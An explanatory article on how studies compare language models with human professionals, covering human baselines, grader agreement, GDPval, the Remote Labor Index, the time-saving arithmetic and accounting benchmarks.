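# Comparing language models with human experts on professional tasks

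## The parts of a comparison between a model and a professional

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then writes text, computer code, spreadsheets and slides. As people began using these models for office work, researchers began to compare them with accountants, programmers, physicians, scientists and other professionals. In the basic design, researchers give a person and a model the same work and grade both results. The findings conflict, with studies from a single year putting models far ahead of professionals, level with them and far behind them.

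Much of the conflict comes from choices researchers make before anyone starts work. They choose a task, the people and model to do it, the conditions each side works under, and a way of grading the result.

The task can be a question with one correct answer or a request for a *deliverable*, a finished work product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a working program. It is *underspecified* if the instructions leave out information the worker must find or ask for. A lot of professional work is underspecified, but test writers tend to fill the gaps, because otherwise two people may solve different problems and nobody can grade their work on one scale.

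On the model's side, the conditions are mostly software. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as a browser, a file system or a code interpreter. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that provides those tools, a memory and a working loop. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and scaffold. Too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, and tuning the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score can inflate the result, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

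### Three questions behind the same headline

A headline that AI "beats experts" can be based on whose work is better, who reaches a given quality with less time or money, or how long a task can be before the model fails.

Even within one experiment, comparing quality can give a different result from comparing computing time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human researchers choose experiments on AI research problems, and measured how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score. On that measure, the best models' advantage has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. When they compared final scores regardless of computing time, the models' scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months. Both figures come from the same runs, and either could support a headline about how fast AI is catching up with scientists.

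The cost question sometimes has no answer. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, points out in a July note on metrics that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can do most tasks either more cheaply than people or not at all. If that is right, a finding that a model is cheaper than a professional applies to the tasks the model can already do, and is little guide to the rest of the job.

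A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with a four-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. METR (2026) corrects the common belief that the time horizon is how long a model can work on its own.

### Choosing the people

The *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on a task, which is compared with a model's score. Measuring it is closer to running a second experiment, with its own design, than to looking up a fixed quantity.

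The result of a comparison depends partly on who counts as an expert. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, recruited people with doctorates (74.4%), master's degrees (17.9%) and only bachelor's degrees (7.7%), and matched each person to tasks in their own area. Other studies let people describe their own expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who called themselves experts in the English language got 68.5% right, those who made no such claim got 69.0%, and a local group of students with training in the subject got 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would do better than the self-described experts but worse than the trained students.

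Pay and preparation matter too, since people who earn little for dull work may not try very hard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier claims that software understood language better than people do. In SuperGLUE, a popular set of ten language tests, the human participants' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was not reported for one test. On that test, people got 18.2% of simple two-way choices wrong. People also often answered only a fraction of the questions given to the software, in one case 3%. The software's lead over such a weak human baseline was therefore poor evidence that it understood language better.

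More recent studies take greater care with their human experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills that also require programming, hired biologists with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, checked their résumés, paid them $200 for each finished task and set a limit of five hours. Jaffe and Sherburn did more to prepare their researchers, paying each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

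Both studies restricted the use of AI. The biologists could not use it at all, and the organisers checked for it by reviewing screenshots of their work and comparing their answers with answers from models. Jaffe and Sherburn barred it for designing experiments and interpreting the results, but the same AI coding agent wrote the code for both people and models. A ban makes sense for measuring what a person can do unaided, but less sense for deciding whether an employer should replace a professional, because many professionals now have AI available at work. A time limit raises a similar problem. Five hours is generous for some tasks, but a person who would normally leave a problem overnight and revise the next morning will do worse than they would at work.

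A study also has to choose which human score to report. The mean and the median describe a typical person, while the best score describes the strongest participant. Some studies use a majority vote, which measures a group's combined answer. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is right about 94% of the time. Declerck and colleagues found that SuperGLUE uses votes for some human scores and plain averages for others, so "human performance" had no single meaning even within one set of tests.

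### A worked example

Suppose five professionals do the same task and a grader scores them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 out of 100. A model gets 70.

The professionals' mean and median scores are both 60, so the model beats the average professional by 10 points. It beats three of the five professionals but scores 20 points below the best, who got 90. A press release could truthfully say that the model outperforms the average expert, that it outperforms most experts, or that it falls well short of the best one. A client who can only use work that scores at least 80 may care only that one professional in five meets that standard and the model doesn't.

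Five is also a small sample. By the standard formula for small samples, the 95% confidence interval for the mean (the range of values that fit reasonably well with the data) runs from about 31 to 89. The model's 70 is well within that range, so the study shows that the model beat the average of these five, but not that it beats the average member of the profession. The International Network also calls for human baselines in general to be statistically robust.

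Reporting the best person's score does not solve the problem, because the best score in a small group depends on the size of the group. If the researchers had hired only two of these five people at random, the better of the two would have scored 75 on average. In three of the ten possible pairs, both people score below 70, and the researchers would have reported that the model beat their best expert. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best of at least two experts for each task, which is a harder standard than their average but still far below the best in the field.

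### Grading, and whether graders agree

Graders can check answers against a key when a task has a correct answer, but grading a deliverable takes judgment. A grader can score it against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written in advance. Graders can also make a *blind pairwise comparison*, in which they see two deliverables without knowing who made them and say which is better, or that they tie. Studies usually summarize these comparisons with the *win-or-tie rate*, the share in which the grader judges the model's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. Because expert graders are slow and expensive, some studies replace them with a *model judge*, a language model that does the grading.

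All of these methods rely on *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same work. If competent graders often disagree, the score depends partly on who did the grading. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2025), which used blind pairwise comparison, professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

A raw percentage can mislead, because graders sometimes agree by luck. Statisticians correct for this with a figure called kappa:

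kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. In a study of text labelling, two people agreed on 62.5% of texts when sorting them as positive or negative, and on 52.1% when choosing among six emotions. With two options, people agree about half the time by chance, so kappa was only 0.24 for the first test, against 0.39 for the second. Agreement was not good in either test.

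Those figures come from *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which set out to supply the missing human baseline for text-embedding models. These models turn a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They are used in search engines, for example. *HUME* compared people with 13 models on identical items from 16 existing datasets, some of them in several languages, which made 26 tasks in all. People averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1.

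The best model scored above the human 95% range on 12 of the 26 tasks and below it on two. One of the 12 was the emotion task, where people matched the dataset's labels 45.8% of the time and the best model 75.4%. Some of those labels are odd. One text comes from somebody who feels cheated because they support the family while their partner plays video games for hours, and its label is "joy". A model that has picked up the labelers' habits can outscore a person who answers "anger". The problem was worse in a task that involved sorting academic papers by topic, where the two annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance. People scored 49.2 on that task and the best model scored 84.6. El Assadi and colleagues conclude that "superhuman" scores on such data may reflect a good fit to flawed labels.

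This also applies beyond embedding models. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports high levels of disagreement between people's judgments and the single "correct" answers in a set of common AI tests.

Bad labels are a much less plausible explanation for another result in HUME, though. The models also beat people at ranking documents by relevance to a search, where annotators agreed well. On one set of news articles, the correlation between the two annotators' rankings was 0.85, and people scored 92.7 while the best model scored a perfect 100. The human range on that task also rests on only two people's scores. Each task in the study had one or two annotators, all of them co-authors, and 20 to 50 items. HUME is good evidence that the labels need checking when a model scores above the human baseline, but weaker evidence about how many such scores would hold up after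 the check.

It also shows that the choice between the average and the best matters for models as well as people. People beat the best of the 13 models on 15% of tasks and the median model on 62%.

### Disclosing the baseline

With so many choices open, a reader can interpret a comparison only if the researchers say what they chose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a standard for this after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers the reports that AI companies publish about tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. For each item there is a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. The items on baselines would suit almost any profession:

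| Item | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number, qualifications and field of expertise | How the researchers recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics, such as a mean | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistic, and differences between the human test and the model's |
| Their conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | What motivated them, and how long they actually spent |
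| No human baseline | A reason, and some other point of comparison | Details behind the reason, and the case for the substitute |

Under the standard, a report should also include the level of agreement between human graders, a check of any model judge against human graders or another model judge, and the details of elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues treat elicitation as a problem for people as well as models, because people who lack time, tools or motivation can perform below their ability and set an artificially low baseline. STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could get full marks for fully describing a baseline set by two unmotivated students.

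Actual model reports have fallen short. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it performed well. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

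Even this repair had a flaw, which Reed and colleagues disclosed. On one of the tests, about solving problems in virology laboratories, the experts had to pick every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. This difference is large enough to change a conclusion. On the easier, pick-one version, two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, both scored 59%. That suggests *saturation*, the point at which models score so near a test's practical maximum, which can evidently be well below 100%, that the test no longer separates them. On the harder, pick-all version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

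## Blind judging of finished work against a professional's

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, grades models by blind pairwise comparison with professionals' work. In the Remote Labor Index, a test from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reviewers decide whether a model's work is at least as good as what a freelancer produced for a paying client. The designs are similar, but in early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the human's work 71% of the time on GDPval and 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index.

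### How OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because Patwardhan and colleagues started from the structure of the US economy. They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of GDP, and within each sector they picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To identify these occupations, they had GPT-4o label each task in a US Department of Labor database as digital or not, and weighted the tasks by importance, relevance and frequency. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its weighted work was digital. The final list has 44 occupations because retail has only four. People in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

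The occupations in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) include lawyers, accountants and software developers, as well as registered nurses, pharmacists, concierges and supervisors of police detectives. GDPval covers only the computer-based part of these jobs. For example, a nurse's task might be to write a care plan, but no task involves looking after a patient.

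Professionals from each occupation wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and about one applicant in ten was accepted. Each writer supplied a request, reference files if the task needed them, and the deliverable that answered the request. Other professionals then reviewed each task an average of five times, and the writer revised it. The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI made five per occupation public, and the main published scores come from these 220 tasks.

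Brand and Burnham (2026) describe some of the tasks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet, using a price list and World Health Organization standards that the worker must find online. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to write a report on an insurance claim from two field reports and some images.

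GDPval's human baseline for each task is a single deliverable by the person who wrote the request, who knew exactly what it meant and had comments from reviewers. Another lawyer or accountant seeing the request for the first time might often lose to that person too. GDPval is therefore probably a harder test than a comparison with a typical professional on a normal working day. Having a second professional do each task would show how much harder.

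Other professionals from the same occupation looked at the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, so grading one model took 9 comparisons per task and 1,980 in total, or roughly a year of full-time expert work.

### The scores so far

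When GDPval came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the top score at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%.

A model that equals professionals would have a win-or-tie rate a bit above 50%. Two equally good workers would win equally often, and every tie would count in favour of both, so each would have a win-or-tie rate of 50% plus half the share of ties. If 14% of comparisons are ties, equality is at 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it was behind the professionals. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and lost 26%, which is a clear lead.

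Some of the early losses were easy to fix. GPT-5 often produced files with formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told it to convert its documents to images and check them before finishing. They also improved the scaffold and had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. The black squares disappeared, and the model inspected its own work 97% of the time, up from 15%. Its win rate rose by about five percentage points without any new knowledge of law or accounting. This is a real improvement because formatting is part of professional work, but it's also a reason not to read the scores as a measure of expertise alone.

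OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval score would rise, and it did. Developers can therefore improve their models at this kind of task by training for it. Customers benefit if the improvement carries over to other office work, but the higher score is misleading if the training mostly helps with short, fully described requests like the ones in the test.

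OpenAI later launched GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval score, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called "notably absent". The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* do not include it. The table for professional work covers AutomationBench, computer-aided design, web research, reading sheet music, and OpenAI's own sets of design and data science tasks. Like Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table has no human baseline. On AutomationBench, for example, it lists only Astra's score of 41.4% and its predecessor's 18.1%.

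GDPval may have become less useful for telling strong models apart. Patwardhan and colleagues expected to avoid saturation because they could replace the human deliverables with better ones from newer models. Brand and Burnham are less sure how high a win rate against the human deliverables can go, since some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. For example, if the task is to answer a customer's question about a pension plan, a response can hardly be better than a correct and polite email.

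### How reliable are the graders?

Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement between GDPval's human graders. They counted two identical verdicts as full agreement, opposite verdicts as none, and a tie against a win or loss as half. If the work were evenly matched and there were no ties, graders would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 71% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.4.

Graders agree by chance much more often when one side nearly always loses. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study's cost analysis, had a win rate of 12.5%. If two graders each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time and the professional's work the rest of the time, they would agree on 78% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues did find more agreement on weaker models, which they explained by saying that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. That's probably true, but chance agreement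 would also produce some of the increase. They decided against kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because their verdicts include ties. Weighted versions of kappa can handle such verdicts and would have made the agreement figure easier to interpret.

If graders disagree because they sometimes make mistakes, those mistakes pull every model's win rate towards 50%, because a bad deliverable occasionally wins and a good one occasionally loses. GPT-4o would then be further behind professionals than its score suggests, and GPT-5.2 Pro further ahead. But some disagreement is presumably about taste. If one manager wants a two-page memo and another wants ten pages with charts, neither is wrong.

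The blinding was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not edit the contents. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who recognized AI work might have marked it down because they distrust AI, or up because they find it impressive, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Asking graders to guess the author of each deliverable would at least show how often they can identify it.

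OpenAI also built a model judge based on GPT-5. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance agreement is about 50%, so only about 21 points separate chance from human agreement. The judge agreed less with humans when it graded OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to prefer their own writing. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access or a programming language it could not run. OpenAI offers the judge as a cheaper substitute but still recommends human graders.

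### What happens when the model loses

A loss can mean that the model's work was slightly worse or that it was dangerous. To find out which, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost.

In a little under half of the ratings, the new expert found the work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. In another 23%, the expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's version was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. Catastrophic work is work that would do serious harm if somebody used it, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer.

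These are shares of GPT-5's losses, not of all its work. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. So at most about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, and at most about 2% were catastrophic.

Two percent is a lot for a pharmacist, but perhaps not for someone who drafts internal slides that a colleague will check. The experts in this exercise rated only GPT-5's work, so we can't compare this figure with how often professionals make catastrophic mistakes on the same tasks. A win-or-tie rate can't show this risk, because it counts a catastrophic loss the same as a narrow one.

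### Does trying the model first save time?

OpenAI announced that models could do GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that these figures include only the model's running time and fees, not human oversight, corrections or the work of fitting the result into a real workplace.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens with some of that work included. Suppose a professional gives the task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. Then

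expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time a professional needs to review its work, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. The professional always spends R on the review, and also spends H when the model fails, which happens in a share 1 − w of cases.

On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which is where a speed-up of 90 comes from (404 / 4.5). Its win rate was 39%, so the expected time is

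4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That saves 44 of the 404 minutes, a 1.12-fold speed-up. Nearly all of the 90-fold advantage disappears because the professional still has to read the work and then redo most of it.

The method saves time only if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which means that w has to be greater than (M + R) / H. With GPT-5's figures this is 113.5 / 404, or about 28%. GPT-4o was well below that level, and using it this way would have made professionals slower:

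| Model | Win rate | Speed-up from the model's time alone | Try once, then do it yourself | Keep trying until the work is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A number below 1 means the professional loses time. The fastest model in the table is also the worst to use, because its speed doesn't shorten the review.

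For the same reason, faster models would hardly help. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the speed-up would have risen from 1.12 to only 1.14. A higher win rate would help more. At 60%, GPT-5.2 Pro's share of outright wins, the speed-up would be about 1.5 if the other figures stayed the same. A model that always won would make the professional only 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable. To get beyond that, people would have to check faster or check only some of the work.

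The last column assumes the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success as the first. GPT-5 would then need about 2.6 attempts on average. I'd be wary of that assumption if the attempts fail for a common reason, since a model that can't read a certain file type will fail every time. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the assumption can also err in the other direction, because professionals learn from a failed attempt, improve the prompt and review the next attempt faster.

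The formula also has no term for several things that matter in practice:

- **Writing the request.** GDPval's tasks arrive with complete instructions. At work, somebody has to write them, and if that takes 44 minutes longer than just starting the job, GPT-5's advantage is gone.
- **Partly usable work.** The formula treats a rejected draft as worthless, although experts found many of GPT-5's losing deliverables acceptable. Editing a decent draft usually takes less time than starting again.
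- **Checking the human's work.** Professionals also review their own work or have a supervisor do it, and sometimes the result isn't good enough. The formula charges only the model for review.
- **Expensive mistakes.** In money, the method saves about $54 on a task that would otherwise cost $361. Suppose 2% of deliverables are catastrophic and reviewers miss one in ten of those. One task in 500 then causes serious harm, and the savings disappear if the harm costs more than about $27,000 on average.

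The result is also sensitive to H, which the task writers estimated and reviewers checked. Elsewhere in the paper, the average for the same 220 tasks is 9.49 hours (569 minutes) instead of 404 minutes. With that figure, the break-even win rate falls from 28% to 20%, and GPT-5's speed-up rises to about 1.24. With either figure, the speed-up is modest and far below 90-fold.

### The Remote Labor Index

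The Remote Labor Index uses real paid jobs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the organisers collected 550 past projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and kept 240. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The projects took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost a mean of $633 (median $200). A few big projects pull the means up.

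Most of the work is multimedia. Brand and Burnham describe one project to make a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another to arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments. The organisers left out jobs that require physical work or talking to the client, and jobs whose success takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

Reviewers compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass, called the automation rate, is a similar measure to a win-or-tie rate. Unlike GDPval's graders, the reviewers know which deliverable is the human reference.

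Three reviewers vote on each project, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement. This is very weak evidence that reviewers agree on which projects succeeded, because the best agent at launch passed only 2.5% of projects. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree 95% of the time. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that these reviewers are more reliable than GDPval's, who agreed 71% of the time. Agreement on newer models, which pass far more often, would be a better test.

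The top score has risen quickly:

| When | Best model | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Converted to project counts, the step from 2.5% to 4.2% was only four projects, which could easily be luck. The later steps are too big to be luck. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Fable 5's first published score was slightly different, at 16.1%, because the US government restricted access to the model after it had done 218 projects.

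The November figure comes from the comparisons Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, which Hinchcliffe (2026) summarises in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. In the same comparisons, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Hinchcliffe warns that the top score is not the share of the world's jobs that AI can take over, because the projects are a restricted sample and employment involves more than finishing projects.

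The organisers also tried replacing the human reviewers with a model judge, but it performed worse than OpenAI's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tuning the judge until its overall pass rate matched the human one on four earlier agents. It then passed far too many projects from two newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3% respectively. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

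One project shows how a judge can go wrong. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right software and look around, and current AI models are weak at that kind of computer use.

### Why the two tests are so far apart

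GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning effort and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort. The difference in effort can't explain much of the gap, because going from low to high effort raised GPT-5's score on GDPval by only about six points.

Project length may explain less of the Remote Labor Index's low scores than the average lengths suggest. The averages usually quoted are 7 hours for GDPval and 29 for the Remote Labor Index, and Brand and Burnham give the longer projects as one reason for the low scores. Models win less often on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The difference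 in length is also smaller for typical tasks, with medians of 5 hours for GDPval's public set and 11.5 for the Remote Labor Index. Typical tasks are worth almost the same amount of money, about $175 and $200.

That leaves task content as the more convincing explanation. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, which models can write directly or produce with a little code. An animation or a 3D model has to look right from every angle and stay consistent between files, and language models are generally weaker at images, sound and video than at text. The failures fit this explanation. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, often work that looked childish or amateurish, and incomplete deliverables in 35.7%, with some projects having both problems. The early successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are close to GDPval's tasks, along with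 some audio and image work.

The third explanation is elicitation, about which Brand and Burnham had specific complaints. In the original tests, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Their computers ran Linux, so they couldn't use Photoshop or Fusion 360, a popular design program, and had to use weaker free alternatives. In another setup, the scaffold pushed models towards a particular video generator that was bad at showing text, and its mistakes were counted against the models.

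The organisers told Brand and Burnham that they had since installed more software and allowed much more time. Claude Opus 4.5 had these improvements and still scored only about 4%, which suggests that the poor setup wasn't the main problem. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving models up to 24 hours and over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each deliverable so that the first could revise it. It also raised the budget from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The computers still ran Linux, so the complaint about Photoshop and Fusion 360 applies to this setup too.

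The new setup arrived together with new models, so it's hard to say how much of the jump from 4.2% to 15.8% came from each. Rerunning Opus 4.6 in the new setup would help separate them. Better elicitation clearly doesn't explain the whole jump, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also had the new setup and scored 6.3% and 8.3%.

Brand and Burnham also object that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and models can search the web. About 5% of the tasks are set in what is now the past, such as one asking for an energy market outlook for the first half of 2025. A model that does this task later can look up what happened, while the professional had to predict it. This could inflate scores a little, but 5% of tasks can't account for a rise from 47.6% to 74%.

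They also wonder whether graders judge the work as a paying customer would, or just by how it looks. GPT-5 did better when given a prompt about formatting, which shows that looks matter. But graders spent over an hour on each comparison, which suggests they considered more than the layout.

Brand and Burnham's main objection to both tests is that the model gets one complete request, works alone and hands in one result. Employees ask questions, get feedback, keep track of several projects and know how their company likes things done. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more tasks to models and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do, rather than that models can take over whole jobs.

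Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where a model has to gather the context itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's rubrics. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

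## Accountants, executives and analysts given the same tasks as models

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare each model with a single piece of finished human work. Other studies give a group of professionals the same task as the models and score everyone with the same rubric, so researchers can see how much people differ from each other and how long they take. But the scores depend a great deal on what the people know about the rubric before they start. In an August 2026 study of European business decisions, the people finished far ahead of every model, but they had written the criteria themselves. Accountants finished far behind the models in a study two months later, in which the tasks contained traps they had to find.

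### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

At the end of each month, accountants "close" a company's books. They check that its records agree with each other, correct mistakes and add any costs that belong to the month. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test of this work run by Mercor, a company that hires professionals as contractors to help train AI. Twelve certified public accountants, who hold the main US licence, worked on four closing tasks. For each task, they had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

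The accountants scored about 37% on average. Their individual attempts scored from 0% to about 90%, and most took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each of which took ten minutes or less. Among earlier models, GPT-4o scored close to zero on the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

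Twelve accountants is a small sample, especially when their scores vary this much. If the standard deviation between accountants were 30 points, the 95% confidence interval for their average would run from about 18% to 56%. Claude scored far above that range, so an unusually weak sample of accountants can't explain its lead. The date when models caught up is less certain, because a different twelve accountants might have averaged 50% and stayed ahead of o3 for longer.

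Barton doesn't say how many attempts the accountants made without AI. Twelve people doing four tasks makes 48 attempts, but some presumably involved AI, because Mercor designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants. If half did, the 37% comes from 24 attempts, or six per task. Claude's 20 attempts also cover only four tasks, presumably with five attempts at each. They are good evidence that Claude is consistent on these four tasks, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on others.

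Claude cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, while the accountants, at the median US wage for their profession, cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. This ratio reflects both price and accuracy. If the accountants met 37% of the criteria, they cost about $3.80 per criterion in the rubric, whether they met it or not (0.37 × $10.35). That is 18 times Claude's cost, and the accountants' lower accuracy accounts for the rest of the gap.

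Neither figure includes the cost of checking the work. On GDPval, review time used up most of the savings from a fast model. Claude made no mistakes here, but an employer wouldn't know that in advance, and someone checking its table would have to look for the same traps that most of the accountants fell into.

### How hard were the tasks?

Mercor calls the participants junior accountants, although all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years of experience. Many firms would no longer call such a person a junior. The task writers had expected a junior to score 30% and even a mid-level accountant to score only 55%. The participants scored 37%, which is closer to the prediction for juniors, so the label fits their scores better than it fits their experience. Mercor tested no senior accountants.

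Although simplified, the tasks were this hard because they came from APEX-Accounting, an earlier Mercor test whose makers kept the tasks that models did worst on. As the writers made tasks harder for models, they added realistic requirements that were difficult to spot. These requirements built on each other, so missing one number could lead to a very low score.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the original test in which an accountant has to check whether a small law firm correctly recorded costs it paid on behalf of its clients. The firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense instead of as money advanced for a client. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared the two relevant records and concluded that they agreed because both showed a balance of zero. It found a smaller labelling mistake worth $2,950, but it never opened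 the document that would have revealed the main error, and it met only 11 of the 24 criteria.

People can lose points in the same way. If a final figure depends on ten steps and an accountant gets each step right 90% of the time, the final figure will be right only 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), assuming the mistakes are independent. An average score of 37% could therefore come from accountants who got most of the individual steps right. Claude faced the same scoring, so the scoring doesn't explain why it won, but it may make the accountants look less competent than they are. One of the task writers told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results."

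Barton argues that some test tasks, such as the accounting tasks, have become too hard for any one person. Groups of experts now spend tens of hours building a task, so a single expert couldn't complete it without similar time and help.

Mercor's own earlier work is hard to reconcile with this. As a final check on APEX-Accounting, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of the original tasks, not the simplified ones, to independent experts who had never seen them and had only the request and the company's files. Their answers matched the official ones on 273 of 276 criteria, or about 99%. The best of nine models scored 56.4% on the full set of 160 tasks.

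It would also be a mistake to conclude from these numbers that accountants are far ahead of AI, the opposite of Mercor's headline. The check was meant to find errors in the answer key, not to provide a human baseline with a stated time limit and a described group of participants. The experts may have been much more senior than the 12 accountants, or taken far longer. Still, the two results differ so much that 37% can't be how accountants in general score on this type of task. Timing a few senior accountants on the four simplified tasks would show how much of the difference comes from experience.

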